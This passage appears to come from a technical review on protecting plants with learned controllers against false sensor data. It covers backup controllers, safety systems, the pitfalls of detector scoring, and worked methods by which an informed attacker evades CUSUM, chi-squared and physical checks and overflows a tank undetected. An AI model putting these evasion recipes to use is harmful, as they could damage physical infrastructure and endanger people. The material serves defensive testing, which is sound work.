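If the software replaces a suspect sensor's readings with predictions after an alarm, it should do so only for a limited time and then switch to another response. Operators may not notice the growing error, because the policy steers the predicted level towards its target and the display looks steady while the true level drifts. Errors grow faster in an unstable plant. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, an error grows tenfold in about 24 steps.

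The starting value also has to come from before the attack, because by the time CUSUM detects the gradual attack on the tank, the reported level is 45 millimetres too low.

### The Simplex arrangement

A longer-lasting response is to hand control to a simpler controller. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, reliable one. A decision module monitors the plant and chooses between them. The module often cannot determine whether the complex controller's command is correct, but it can calculate whether the plant would remain in a state from which the simple controller could recover. It rejects any command that might take the plant out of such a state.

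Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the switching rule has to suit the particular plant. For the example tank, suppose the module checks the level every 10 seconds. At worst, with the inlet fully open and the outlet shut, the water rises 30 millimetres before the next check, 30 more during switching and 45 while the valve closes. Allowing another 21 millimetres for undetected sensor error brings the total to 126 millimetres, so the module has to switch when the water is about 0.17 metres above the normal maximum.

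Engineers disagree about how much of this to verify in advance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the traditional design, in which they certify the decision module and the backup controller before use. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a second approach, which assumes nothing about the backup and instead keeps a recently computed safe trajectory ready. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) also describes a method that runs checks during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance. In one case study, this method provably prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

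These guarantees assume that the decision module has the plant's true state. Simplex protects against a faulty controller, but a false reading can cause errors in the policy, the module and the backup at once. In the original attack on the tank, the reported level starts 0.4 metres below the normal maximum, so the module does not switch to the backup. A PID backup that uses the same reading would also keep filling the tank.

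*S3A* (2012) extends Simplex to handle malware in the complex controller by monitoring the computer's behaviour as well as the plant's. It builds on an earlier design that runs the backup and the decision module on a separate chip. The separate chip protects the code but not the sensors, so the backup and the decision module also need readings that reach them by a separate path. For the tank, the backup could be as simple as two separately wired float switches, one to open the inlet at a low level and one to close it at a high level.

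### Independent safety systems

Unlike a backup controller, which keeps the plant running, an independent safety system only stops it. The safety system needs its own sensor and logic, and its own shut-off valve because the policy's valve may be jammed open. Nothing on the policy's network should be able to override it. If the tank's safety relay reacts in one second and its valve closes in 30 seconds, the water can rise another 48 millimetres after the float switch trips, so the switch should trip no higher than 0.25 metres above the normal maximum.

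An independent safety system protects the plant only if it works, and the independent switch at Buncefield was out of action when the tank overflowed. Attackers can also target the safety system. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) lists TRITON, malware aimed at industrial safety systems, among notable attacks. A safety system that engineers can reprogram over the plant network is only partly independent.

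### Alarms triggered on purpose

An attacker who can't overflow the tank may still be able to trigger its alarms. If every alarm stops the water supply for four hours, six false readings a day can keep it off permanently. If an alarm instead caps the inflow for ten minutes, the same six readings disrupt control for only an hour a day.

Responses should therefore become more severe only as the danger grows. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues propose two levels of warning, a lower one that triggers evidence collection and a higher one that triggers safety measures before damage occurs. The warning level depends on both how close the plant is to an unsafe state and whether an attacker could push it there undetected. In a simulated chemical plant, the warnings came well before an attack could do damage, but Azzam and colleagues left the detailed choice of responses to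 later work.

For the tank, an alarm when the water level is low could start logging and cap the inflow. An alarm above 0.17 metres could activate the backup, and the float switch could shut the inlet. The level reading used to choose between these responses has to come from a protected sensor, because otherwise an attacker could fake a dangerous level and force a shutdown.

#### Returning to normal

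In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control forever after it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) can return control once the system is safe and stable. After a suspected attack, the backup should also keep control until an independent measurement confirms the suspect reading, because small residuals alone don't prove that the attack is over.

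Phan and colleagues also retrain a neural controller after it proposes an unsafe command. Retraining makes sense if the policy is flawed, but if a false reading caused the handover, the training data may be false too. Training during operation should stop at the alarm and resume only after someone has removed the suspect data.

The handover itself can disturb the plant. If a PID backup has been running in the background with a level reading that is too low, its sum of past errors has kept growing, and it may open the inlet wide when it takes over. The software should reset that sum before the handover.

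A smoother option is to blend the two commands, as *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes:

$$u = W_1 u_{policy} + W_2 u_{backup}$$

Blending the policy's commands with the backup's works better for gradually returning control to the policy than for handling an emergency. With equal weights, if the policy commands an inlet flow of 0.03 cubic metres per second and the backup commands zero, the inlet still supplies 0.015 cubic metres per second. At that rate, with the outlet shut, the tank overflows in 200 seconds.

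#### Limits on repeated switching

Frequent handovers between the policy and the backup wear out valves and can make a plant oscillate. The engineer can set a minimum time between returns to the policy and a maximum number per day, after which the backup stays in control until a person intervenes. These limits should never block a switch to the backup. Otherwise, an attacker could use up the day's allowance with harmless alarms and then attack while the policy cannot be replaced.

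If a plant switches to a backup controller after an alarm, an attacker can still force it to run on the backup for long periods. The harm depends on how well the backup performs. In the data centre that Zhan and colleagues studied, going back to the old controls would lose only the energy saving, a modest loss compared with a shutdown.

### Automated response to a break-in

Le and Stadler note that industrial security guidelines leave responses to intrusions largely to human operators. They trained an agent to respond automatically on an emulated network with three supervisory computers, two industrial controllers and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives packet counts from the network and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can wait, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its credentials and network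 address, which can briefly interrupt operations.

The scoring weighs that disruption against the harm from the attack. The agent loses 10 points per interval for each tampered process, 2 points for each computer it resets, and 3 points for each process it resets. It also loses points for intruders who gain access to a computer, which encourages it to act before they reach a tank.

The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the network's state and updates them as new counts arrive. Le and Stadler ran it 20 times against each of three attack strategies, and it performed almost as well as an agent that could observe the network's state and the attacker's actions directly. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender would have to guess.

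Le and Stadler left operational safety for later work, so their results give little evidence about whether such resets are physically safe. Their model assigns a tampered process the same penalty whether its tank is half empty or about to overflow, and it assumes that resets take effect immediately. Suppose the example tank's controller takes 60 seconds to restart, with the inlet valve at its normal opening and the outlet shut. The water would rise 12 centimetres in that time. An automatic response should therefore move the valves to a safe position before it resets the controller.

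### Running the plant by hand

A person can take over for long only if the plant can run without its central controls. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed 696 industrial security practitioners, and Jason Christopher presented the results in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15 percent said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent didn't know.

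Many outages last much longer than forty-eight hours. In *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, Hinton (2026) reports that 31 percent of the ransomware incidents in the survey disabled a facility or system for 8 to 30 days, and 11 percent did so for one to three months.

Senior executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the company's office IT, and 62 percent expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Hinton cautions that the two surveys used different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives replied.

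The 15 percent figure is also a self-assessment, and it concerns the loss of the whole central control system. A plant that loses only its learned policy can often go back to its PID loops, so more plants could probably cope with that. Many more organizations have a plan than can run by hand for days. In 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56 percent of organizations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident.

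Drills often leave out the people who would do the work. Executives told SANS that only 58 percent of their incident exercises require plant managers and frontline operators to attend. Losing one or two key people would delay the response or put it at severe risk, according to 68 percent of practitioners. A plant with a learned controller can schedule regular shifts with the controller off, measure how long operators need to take control, and use that time in the response budget.

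## Testing how much damage an undetected attacker can do

All of those responses begin with an alarm, so an attacker who never triggers one escapes them. An engineer judging a detector therefore needs to know how much damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm. The share of attacks the detector catches is a poor measure of this, because it depends on who chooses the attacks.

Urbina and colleagues launched several random attacks on the acid dosing in SWaT, the Singapore water treatment testbed, and a CUSUM test detected all of them. The same test never detects an attacker who knows the threshold and keeps the test statistic just below it. Lowering the threshold doesn't change this, because the attacker switches to a smaller forgery. The ROC curve, the usual graph for comparing detectors, plots detection rate against false alarms but uses the same attacks at every threshold, so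 it doesn't show the effect of an attacker adapting.

Published detection rates vary with the attack for the same reason. Al-Eryani cites a detector for mobile networks that caught 62 to 99 percent of attacks, depending on how far the attacker amplified the false values. Hoque and colleagues ran a test for unexpected changes over time on a small simulated power grid. It caught every forgery that grew by 0.1 degrees of voltage angle per step, but only 10 percent of those that grew by 0.02 degrees.

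### Damage against the time between false alarms

Urbina and colleagues replaced the detection rate with the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time. Their attacker controls a sensor and knows the physical model, the test and the threshold. If $y_i$ are the true values, $y_i^a$ the false readings, $S_k$ the test statistic and *T* the length of the attack, the damage at threshold τ is

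$$\max_{y^a}\; \frac{\max_i \|y_i - y_i^a\|}{T} \qquad \text{subject to } S_k \le \tau \text{ at every step}$$

The engineer computes a new attack for each threshold and plots the damage it does against the average time between false alarms at that threshold. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage for the same average time between false alarms.

The two axes need different data. Records from the working plant are best for measuring false alarms, but nobody can safely attack a working plant, so researchers usually have to measure damage in a simulator. A testbed can provide both kinds of data, but less well, because it is smaller than a real plant and some attacks would break it. Andersson and Dán similarly note that normal data are enough to estimate a detector's false-alarm rate, but that its rate of missed attacks is hard to estimate without representative attacks.

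Testers can replace the deviation with any other harm that matters at the plant, such as spoiled product. Urbina and colleagues compute the attack greedily, taking the most harmful reading that passes the test at each step. An attacker who plans ahead may do better, so the result is a lower bound on the damage an undetected attacker can do. Finding the worst undetected attack isn't always possible. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of such measures, describes a nonlinear system for which this computation was intractable.

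A mathematical proof can provide an upper limit on the damage. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, proves a limit on how far false sensor data can shift a prediction without triggering the monitor. It then tests an attacker who knows the monitor's threshold and searches for the largest undetected shift. If the search finds a shift close to the limit, the engineer knows the true worst case fairly precisely, because it lies between the two.

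### The bound for the example tank

Suppose a test on the example tank predicts each level from the previous reading and the metered flows. An attacker who can replace the reading and see the flow meters knows this prediction exactly, so each false reading can differ from it by the full limit τ. Because each prediction starts from the last false reading, the errors add up. After *k* readings, the hidden error $b_k$ can reach

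$$b_k = k\tau \;\text{ (single limit)}, \qquad b_k = \tau + k\delta \;\text{ (CUSUM)}$$

With CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold τ only once, and after that can add only the allowance δ at each step.

The noise in one such residual has a standard deviation of 7 millimetres, so an attacker can add up to 21 millimetres of error per reading without exceeding a limit of three standard deviations. The table gives the time until the hidden error reaches 0.3 metres, the distance between the normal maximum and the overflow, and the time until water spills with the outlet open. For CUSUM, the table leaves out the extra error an attacker can add once by using up the threshold.

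| Test | Hidden error per reading | Error reaches 0.3 m | Tank overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single limit, 5 standard deviations | 35 mm | 1.5 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Single limit, 3 standard deviations | 21 mm | 2.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| CUSUM on absolute residuals, allowance 7 mm | 7 mm | 7 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| CUSUM on signed residuals, allowance 1 mm | 1 mm | 50 minutes | 51.5 minutes |

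An attacker who uses up a CUSUM threshold of 35 millimetres at the start saves less than a minute with the larger allowance and about six minutes with the smaller one. The signed test can use a smaller allowance because a reading that is 5 millimetres too high raises one residual and lowers the next, so noise mostly cancels in a sum of signed residuals but not in a sum of absolute values.

The overflow times show why damage should be measured in the plant rather than in the readings. Raising the single limit from three to five standard deviations lets the attacker falsify the level much faster, but the tank overflows only 13 seconds sooner, because the inlet can't raise the water by more than 10 millimetres per reading. With Gaussian noise, the same change lengthens the average time between false alarms from about an hour to 200 days. This is another reason to combine a high single limit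 with a signed CUSUM.

The extra speed matters more if the outlet shuts. With the inlet at its normal flow, the water then rises 20 millimetres per reading, and a limit of 21 millimetres lets the attacker hide the entire rise. The tank overflows in 2.5 minutes without an alarm. With a limit of 7 millimetres, the attacker soon has to let the reading rise, and the policy starts to close the valve.

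### Setting thresholds against an attacker who adapts

In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) chose detection thresholds based on how much damage an undetected attacker could do. They used the Tennessee Eastman process, a common simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements. For each of five safety-critical sensors, a detector predicted the reading from other sensors and control signals, using linear regression, a neural network or the average of the two.

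The neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than linear regression, but they often let an undetected attacker falsify the critical readings by a larger amount. A small prediction error on normal data is therefore not enough reason to choose a detector. An attacker can search for combinations of readings where the network's prediction is badly wrong, and these may never occur in normal operation.

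Ghafouri and colleagues then adjusted the linear detectors' thresholds in rounds. In each round, they computed the most damaging undetected attack, tightened the threshold for the sensor where it did the most damage, and loosened the threshold where it did the least. At first, they tightened the threshold for the level in one vessel and loosened the one for the reactor's temperature. The adjustment greatly reduced the worst damage without increasing total false alarms, which they had set at about one an hour. However, they measured damage as the error in a reading, and errors in level and temperature may not be equally dangerous.

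*False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) designs the whole detection test to minimize the range of states into which an undetected attacker can push the plant, while capping the false-alarm rate. The method doesn't assume a known noise distribution. The paper tests it on a simulated three-tank system.

### The 2016 experiments

Urbina and colleagues applied their measure to two parts of SWaT, to records from a working water utility, and to a simulated power grid.

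In SWaT's acid dosing, a pump adds acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes, pipes and probes. The researchers ran ten undetected attacks, averaging four minutes each, against CUSUM tests based on three models. The attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 against the most complex nonlinear model, but less than three against a simpler nonlinear model and a linear one. A linear model had caught all the earlier attacks, which were not designed to avoid it.

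The second SWaT test used a tank whose inlet closes when the water reaches 0.8 metres. The tank overflows at 1.1 metres, which leaves the same 0.3-metre margin as in the example tank. The attacker reported a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, a test on single residuals allowed large spills unless its threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. A CUSUM that averaged 170 minutes between false alarms prevented a spill.

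At the utility, the researchers could only observe traffic. They recorded more than 200 gigabytes from a network with over 100 controllers and calculated which ten-minute forgeries would have passed each test. CUSUM again restricted undetected forgeries more. The comparison covers continuously varying signals, which made up only 3.2 percent of those recorded.

In the simulated grid, the attacker controlled the actuators and knew future electricity demand. The control rule made a large difference. A proportional controller, which responds only to the current error, let the attacker hold the frequency away from 60 hertz. Adding an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error, brought the frequency back to 60 hertz, although the frequency could still deviate sharply for a short time.

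Integral control helped against tampered commands but not against false sensor readings. The integral term corrects the measured error, so if the sensor reads too low, the controller drives the reading to its target and leaves the true value too high. An engineer who tests a learned policy only with tampered commands could therefore think it much safer than it is.

CUSUM did better than single-residual tests in the testbed, the utility records and the simulation, so that ranking is fairly convincing. The absolute numbers are less useful to a plant because the published curves extend only to about two minutes between false alarms for the acid dosing, six for the grid and 17 for the utility. No operator could work with so many false alarms, and at a tolerable rate the undetected damage would be greater.

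### The KTH heater experiment

The attacker in those tests knew the detector's prediction at every step. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (Umsonst and Sandberg, 2021) tested how an attacker could obtain that knowledge. Its attacker knew every formula and constant and could read and alter the measurements, but could not see the live values inside the controller or detector.

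The experiment at KTH Royal Institute of Technology used a small teaching device with two heaters and two temperature sensors. A controller that combined a Kalman filter with feedback kept both heaters near 40°C. A second version of the controller added integral action. The detectors were a chi-squared test and a moving average that gives recent residuals more weight. Both detectors had thresholds meant to give one false alarm every 20 readings, or 20 seconds.

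The attack had three stages:

1. The attacker listened to the measurements and ran a copy of the controller until its internal values matched the real ones.
2. For the moving-average detector, the attacker spent two minutes sending readings chosen to reveal the detector's internal value.
3. For half an hour, the attacker sent the readings that an optimization had chosen to raise the temperature most without an alarm.

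| Controller and detector | Predicted rise | Measured rise | Alarms in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No integral action, moving average | 4.8°C | 3.6°C | none |
| No integral action, chi-squared | 16.8°C | 18.1°C | none |
| Integral action, moving average | 9.1°C | 14.1°C | several |

At the same nominal false-alarm rate, the detector with a memory cut the damage by about four fifths. The real rise exceeded the linear model's predictions in two of the three cases, so an engineer should leave a margin above any calculated worst case.

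When the controller had no integral action, the attacker's copy of it was almost exact after five minutes of listening, because both received the same measurements and the effect of their different starting values faded. With integral action, that effect doesn't fade. The attacker then needed a Kalman filter with the correct noise statistics, and the copy still hadn't converged after half an hour. The small remaining error was enough to trigger the detector during the second stage.

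This protection depends on the attacker not knowing the controller's internal values. The predicted damage was almost twice as large with integral action, so an attacker who got those values some other way would do more harm than before. An operator also might not notice a few extra alarms, because a detector designed to raise a false alarm every 20 seconds would normally raise about six during the two-minute second stage.

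Umsonst and Sandberg also added a little random noise to the internal values of the controller without integral action. The attacker's copy of those values could no longer match them, and the chi-squared test raised an alarm almost as soon as the false readings began. The test's average value stayed above the threshold, which is much clearer evidence of an attack than a few extra alarms. The heater still warmed by nearly 18°C because nothing in the experiment responded to the alarm.

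In a learned controller, the values that need protection are those in the filter, the detector and any memory inside the policy. With a gain of 0.2, the example tank's filter keeps 80 percent of an old error at each reading. An attacker who reads the level and flow signals for three and a half minutes can therefore reproduce the filter's estimate to within 1 percent of the initial error. Keeping the values secret gives little protection if anyone on the network can recalculate them.

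### Attacks that keep the alarm rate normal

During the undetected KTH attacks, the detector's output settled at the threshold and stayed there. The software raised no alarm, but anyone looking at the graph would have noticed. Hashemi and colleagues call an attack that never crosses the threshold a zero-alarm attack, and one that crosses it exactly as often as normal noise does a hidden attack. For a chi-squared statistic *z* with threshold α and normal false-alarm probability *A*, the conditions are

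$$z_k \le \alpha \;\text{ always (zero-alarm)}, \qquad \Pr(z_k > \alpha) = A \;\text{ (hidden)}$$

The hidden attack is potentially much more harmful, because its condition limits how often alarms occur but not how large the residuals are when they do. Hashemi and colleagues simulated a system with two sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. When the hidden attack's alarms had a *z* of twice the threshold, the attacker could push the system only slightly further than in the strongest zero-alarm attack. At ten and a hundred times the threshold, the range of reachable states was visibly larger, and in theory it can grow without limit.

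In the original attack on the example tank, the 0.4-metre jump raised one alarm, which operators could mistake for one of the 23 false alarms a day that occur with a limit of three standard deviations. A second limit at five standard deviations prevents this. Normal noise exceeds it only about once in 200 days, so operators have good reason to investigate every time. The attacker can then add at most 35 millimetres with each routine alarm.

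An attacker can also imitate other statistical properties of normal readings besides the alarm rate. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) trained attacks on reinforcement-learning policies with a limit on how much the sequence of false observations could differ statistically from a normal one. These attacks were much harder for software to detect than earlier ones, and a small study suggested that they were harder for people to detect too. Closer imitation makes an attack somewhat less powerful. In the example tank, residuals that match normal noise in every respect must average zero, so they can't push the reported level steadily in one direction. Imitation weakens the attack much less where a forgery can satisfy all the physical relations exactly.

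### A test procedure for a learned controller

An attack on the policy alone finds readings that would cause harm but may set off an alarm at once. An attack on the detector alone finds readings that pass but may not change the commands. The engineer has to attack the whole chain together:

$$\max_{y^a}\; H(x_0, \dots, x_T) \qquad \text{subject to } S_k \le \tau, \quad x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k,\, \pi(F(y^a_{0:k}))\big)$$

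Here *H* is the physical harm, *x* the true state of the plant, *f* the plant model, π the policy and *F* the filter. The false readings pass through the same filter and policy as real ones, and the constraint applies to every test the plant runs.

An undetected attacker overflows the example tank in 5.4 minutes when the policy acts on raw readings and one-step residuals are limited to three standard deviations. If the policy instead acts on the Kalman filter's estimate, and the same kind of limit applies to the filter's residual, the attacker can shift the estimate by only 3.4 millimetres per reading, and the overflow takes about 16 minutes. The policy and the false-alarm rate are the same in both cases.

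The test can follow this order:

1. Choose a physical harm, such as litres spilled or minutes above a temperature limit.
2. Copy the complete chain, including the automatic response to an alarm, into an offline simulator.
3. Search for the worst undetected attack at several thresholds, starting a new search for each. Begin with the greedy attack, then try methods that plan ahead, and keep the most harmful result.
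4. Repeat the search from different starting conditions, including high levels, start-ups and equipment changes.
5. Measure the time between false alarms at each threshold on the plant's own records, and plot the damage against it.
6. Measure the harm that the automatic response does after a false alarm. Urbina and colleagues suggest this as a counterpart to counting false alarms.

If different search methods find very different amounts of damage, the search is probably still too weak. A policy can also seem safe because its gradients are nearly zero, which stops a gradient-based attack without making the policy less sensitive to large errors. A greedy attack or a random search followed by local improvement may still succeed.

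#### Varying what the attacker knows

The engineer should repeat the search for four attackers, each with more knowledge than the last. The first has only recordings, the second also knows the physical model, the third also knows the thresholds, and the fourth can also see live internal values. The engineer should also vary the number of sensors the attacker controls.

An attacker's access can matter as much as their knowledge. Suppose an attacker on the example tank can add an offset to the level reading but can't replace it, so the sensor's noise stays in the residual. A drift of 21 millimetres per reading would cross a limit of three standard deviations about half the time. A drift of 5 millimetres per reading overflows the tank in just under 12 minutes, with roughly an even chance of at least one alarm before then. An attacker who can replace the reading can overflow the tank in less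 than half that time without causing an alarm.

Results for weaker attackers show how much protection secrecy adds, but the plant's safety shouldn't depend on secrecy. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an attack that a neural network learned without a model of the vehicle. The attack forced a vehicle out of its lane during a lane change while the residual test, set to a 1 percent false alarm rate, stayed at its normal level. Two detectors trained on labelled examples of this attack still missed about 75 percent of its samples.

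#### Repeating the test after retraining

Earlier test results no longer apply after the policy is retrained or the model is refitted, because a new policy responds differently to the same false reading and a refitted model changes which readings pass. Retraining also gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the training data. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) altered the data from which software designs a linear controller. The controller designed from the original data shrank deviations to about 92 percent of their size per step in the long run. With the altered data, deviations grew by a factor of 2.67 per step, although the data's anomaly score stayed at practically zero. This controller would have passed a check on the training data alone, but even a short closed-loop simulation on a trustworthy plant model would have revealed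 the instability.

### What recent studies have tested

Most recent tests cover only part of this procedure. Several attack a learned policy but limit the size of each perturbation instead of requiring the attacker to evade a detector. *MDRC* (2026), a study of traffic-signal control, tests attackers who can query the policy, but it assumes that a separate detector has already flagged the false readings. It therefore evaluates the method for reconstructing the true state on its own, and doesn't measure the damage from an attacker who avoids the detector.

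Other studies require the attacker to evade detectors. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) tests false readings in water networks against CUSUM, chi-squared tests and physical checks. *Baiting AI* (2026) trains an attacker to delay commands or sensor reports on an automated production line. It varies how much the attacker knows, and the attacks were stealthiest when the attacker had full knowledge. One experiment changed the noise, timing and detector settings without retraining the attack. This tests whether the existing attack still works under new conditions, but not what an attacker could do by adapting to them.

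*PHANTOM* (2025) comes closest to a test of the whole chain. It attacks an electric vehicle charging system coordinated by federated learning, in which separate sites train a shared model without pooling their data. Two learning agents choose the attacks and adjust them to avoid detection. They eventually evaded both a rule-based detector and a neural network detector, so the detection rate would have been zero for each. But the largest shift in grid frequency was about 0.0025 hertz with the rule-based detector and 0.001 hertz with the neural network, both far below the 0.5 hertz that can endanger a grid. The neural network may have limited the damage an undetected attack could do, or it may only have made damaging attacks harder for these agents to find, so a stronger search could produce a larger shift.

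| Study | What the attack targeted | What limited the attacker | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Learned robot policy | Size of the perturbation | Exits from the track |
| Chung and Zhang | Learned voltage control | Size of the perturbation | Voltage violations |
| Dash and colleagues | Learned drone control | Preset patterns, some slow and stealthy | Crashes, drift from the proper flight |
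| *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks* | Vehicle changing lanes | Detectors at 1% false alarms | Departure from the lane |
| *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* | Water network | CUSUM, chi-squared, physical checks | Pumping cost, changed flows |
| *Baiting AI* | Production line | Several detectors | Output, defects, wear |
| *PHANTOM* | Learned charging system | Rules or a neural network | Grid frequency |

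No single study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attacked a learned policy, its filter and its detector together, measured physical harm at several false-alarm rates, and repeated the test after retraining. The closest earlier work is Xiong and colleagues' 2022 test of an informed attacker on simulated robots.

### Errors that make a detector look better

Ordinary detection scores are still useful for faults and for attackers who know little about the detector, but several common practices inflate them.

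#### Leaking test data into training

Readings taken seconds apart are nearly identical. If a researcher shuffles them before splitting them into training and test sets, the detector trains on near-copies of the test data. Hoque and colleagues measured the effect on 1,529 half-second windows from a power-grid testbed, using macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over normal operation and five kinds of attack.

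| How they divided the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled at random | 0.96 |
| Contiguous blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Repeated tests on data later than the training data | 0.88 |
| One test on the last quarter of each recording | 0.80 |

Leakage between neighbouring windows explains the first drop. Hoque and colleagues attribute the larger drops to changes in the data over time, which would also occur in a plant. Shuffling raised the scores of the five types of model they tried by 0.05 to 0.12. The four nonlinear types differed from one another by only 0.03 when tested on later data. Shuffling made the most difference for a network that used several successive windows, which scored 0.99 with shuffling and 0.87 without it.

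Even 0.80 may be too high, because the testbed's operators recorded each kind of attack in a separate session, and a detector could learn to recognize the session instead of the attack. The detector's two most important inputs were the number and total length of network packets, which may reflect the day's traffic as much as the attack. A fair test needs normal operation and several attacks in the same recording.

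#### Giving credit for a whole attack

Under point adjustment, a detector that flags any one reading in an attack is scored as if it had flagged them all. Zhou and colleagues note that this raises scores, especially for long attacks. For example, suppose a detector flags 1 percent of readings at random. Readings arrive every 10 seconds, each attack lasts an hour, and attacks make up a tenth of the data. The detector will flag at least one of the 360 readings in 97 percent of the attacks. Its F1 is about 0.94 with point adjustment and 0.02 without.

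*PhaseNet++* (2026) and *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) both avoid point adjustment. An engineer who mainly cares whether an alarm comes in time can instead count each attack once, record the delay before the alarm, and report false alarms per day separately.

#### Letting one easy attack dominate

Scores that count individual readings give long attacks more weight. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives an example from the SWaT records, in which one attack on a pump caused failures across the whole system. The attack was long and easy to detect, so any model that found it got a much higher F1. Separate results for each attack would show whether the model found any other attacks.

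#### Choosing the threshold after the test

Some researchers choose the threshold that gives the best score on the attack data, which an operator can't do before an attack. *PhaseNet++* sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on normal validation data, so an operator could use the same rule. *Where Does Detection Fail?* reports the share of attack readings caught at exactly 1 percent false alarms, but discloses that it uses the test labels to set the threshold for that rate. The number is suitable for comparing detectors but not for predicting how one would perform in a plant.

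In the *PhaseNet++* test set, 546 of 2,626 windows contain attacks, or about one in five. Attacks on a real plant are far rarer, so a much larger share of the detector's alarms there would be false.

These choices can change detectors' rankings as well as their scores. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the ranking changed with the measure, the tuning or how the data were divided. An engineer comparing two products should therefore run both on the same plant records, with thresholds set in advance to give the same time between false alarms, and then search for the most damaging attack that each fails to detect.

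## When false readings satisfy every physical check

Most of the undetected attacks described so far caused a residual just below a threshold, so a better test could reduce the damage. An attacker who controls several sensors may cause no residual at all, because a physical check measures how far the readings are from the nearest combination that physics allows, and false readings can form such a combination.

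Suppose one pipe feeds two others, and meters on the three pipes read 10, 6 and 4 litres per second. The only relation to check is that the inflow equals the sum of the outflows. Changing any one reading breaks this balance, but an attacker who changes all three to 12, 7 and 5 preserves it. No calculation on these three numbers can show that they are false, because they would be correct if more water were flowing.

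When one relation links three readings, an attacker can falsify them in two independent ways that still satisfy the relation, by raising the inflow together with either outflow. Each further independent relation removes one way. The example tank has four readings that bear on its water (level, inflow, outflow and valve position) and two relations (the mass balance and the valve curve), so it also leaves the attacker two ways.

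False readings that pass every check can still overflow the tank. Suppose an attacker controls the level and outflow readings while the water is at its normal maximum. He reports that consumers have started to draw 0.03 cubic metres per second instead of 0.02, and makes the reported level fall as it would under that demand. The policy opens the inlet to compensate, and the reported level settles about 0.1 metres below the maximum. If the policy opens the valve linearly as the reported level falls through that 0.1 metres, the real tank overflows after about 6.6 minutes. The inflow and valve position readings are correct throughout, so they fit the valve curve, and the mass balance shows only ordinary noise over any window. Restarting the calculation from an old, trusted level doesn't help, because the false outflow accounts for the whole fall in the reported level.

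### The proof for linear systems

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed that the standard check on power grids has this weakness. The control centre estimates the voltage angles using the weighted estimate $\hat x$ given earlier and raises an alarm if the residual is too large. In the paper's notation, the readings are *z = Hx + e*, where *H* is the matrix earlier called *C*, and *W* is now the inverse of the error covariance.

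Now let the attacker choose any vector *c* and add *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate and the new residual are

$$\hat x_a = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z + Hc) = \hat x + c$$

$$(z + Hc) - H\hat x_a = z + Hc - H\hat x - Hc = z - H\hat x$$

The estimate moves by *c* and the residual doesn't change, whatever the size of *c*, so the attack causes no additional alarms at any threshold. The ordinary meter error stays in the residual, so false alarms come at the same times as they would without the attack. In the pipe example, the state is the two outflows, and raising both by 1 changes the readings by 2, 1 and 1.

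In the triangle of power lines, readings of 65, 30 and 20 megawatts were out of balance by 15. If the attacker also raises the third reading to 35, the residual is zero.

The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and outages, and alter the right meters, many of which are in guarded substations. However, Liu and colleagues found that falsifying one chosen part of the state usually required altering only 10 of the 1,122 meters in a simulated grid with 300 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet). They also pointed out that experienced staff might notice something odd before acting on a false estimate. A learned controller that acts on its own removes that safeguard unless someone still checks the estimates.

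### Nonlinear plants

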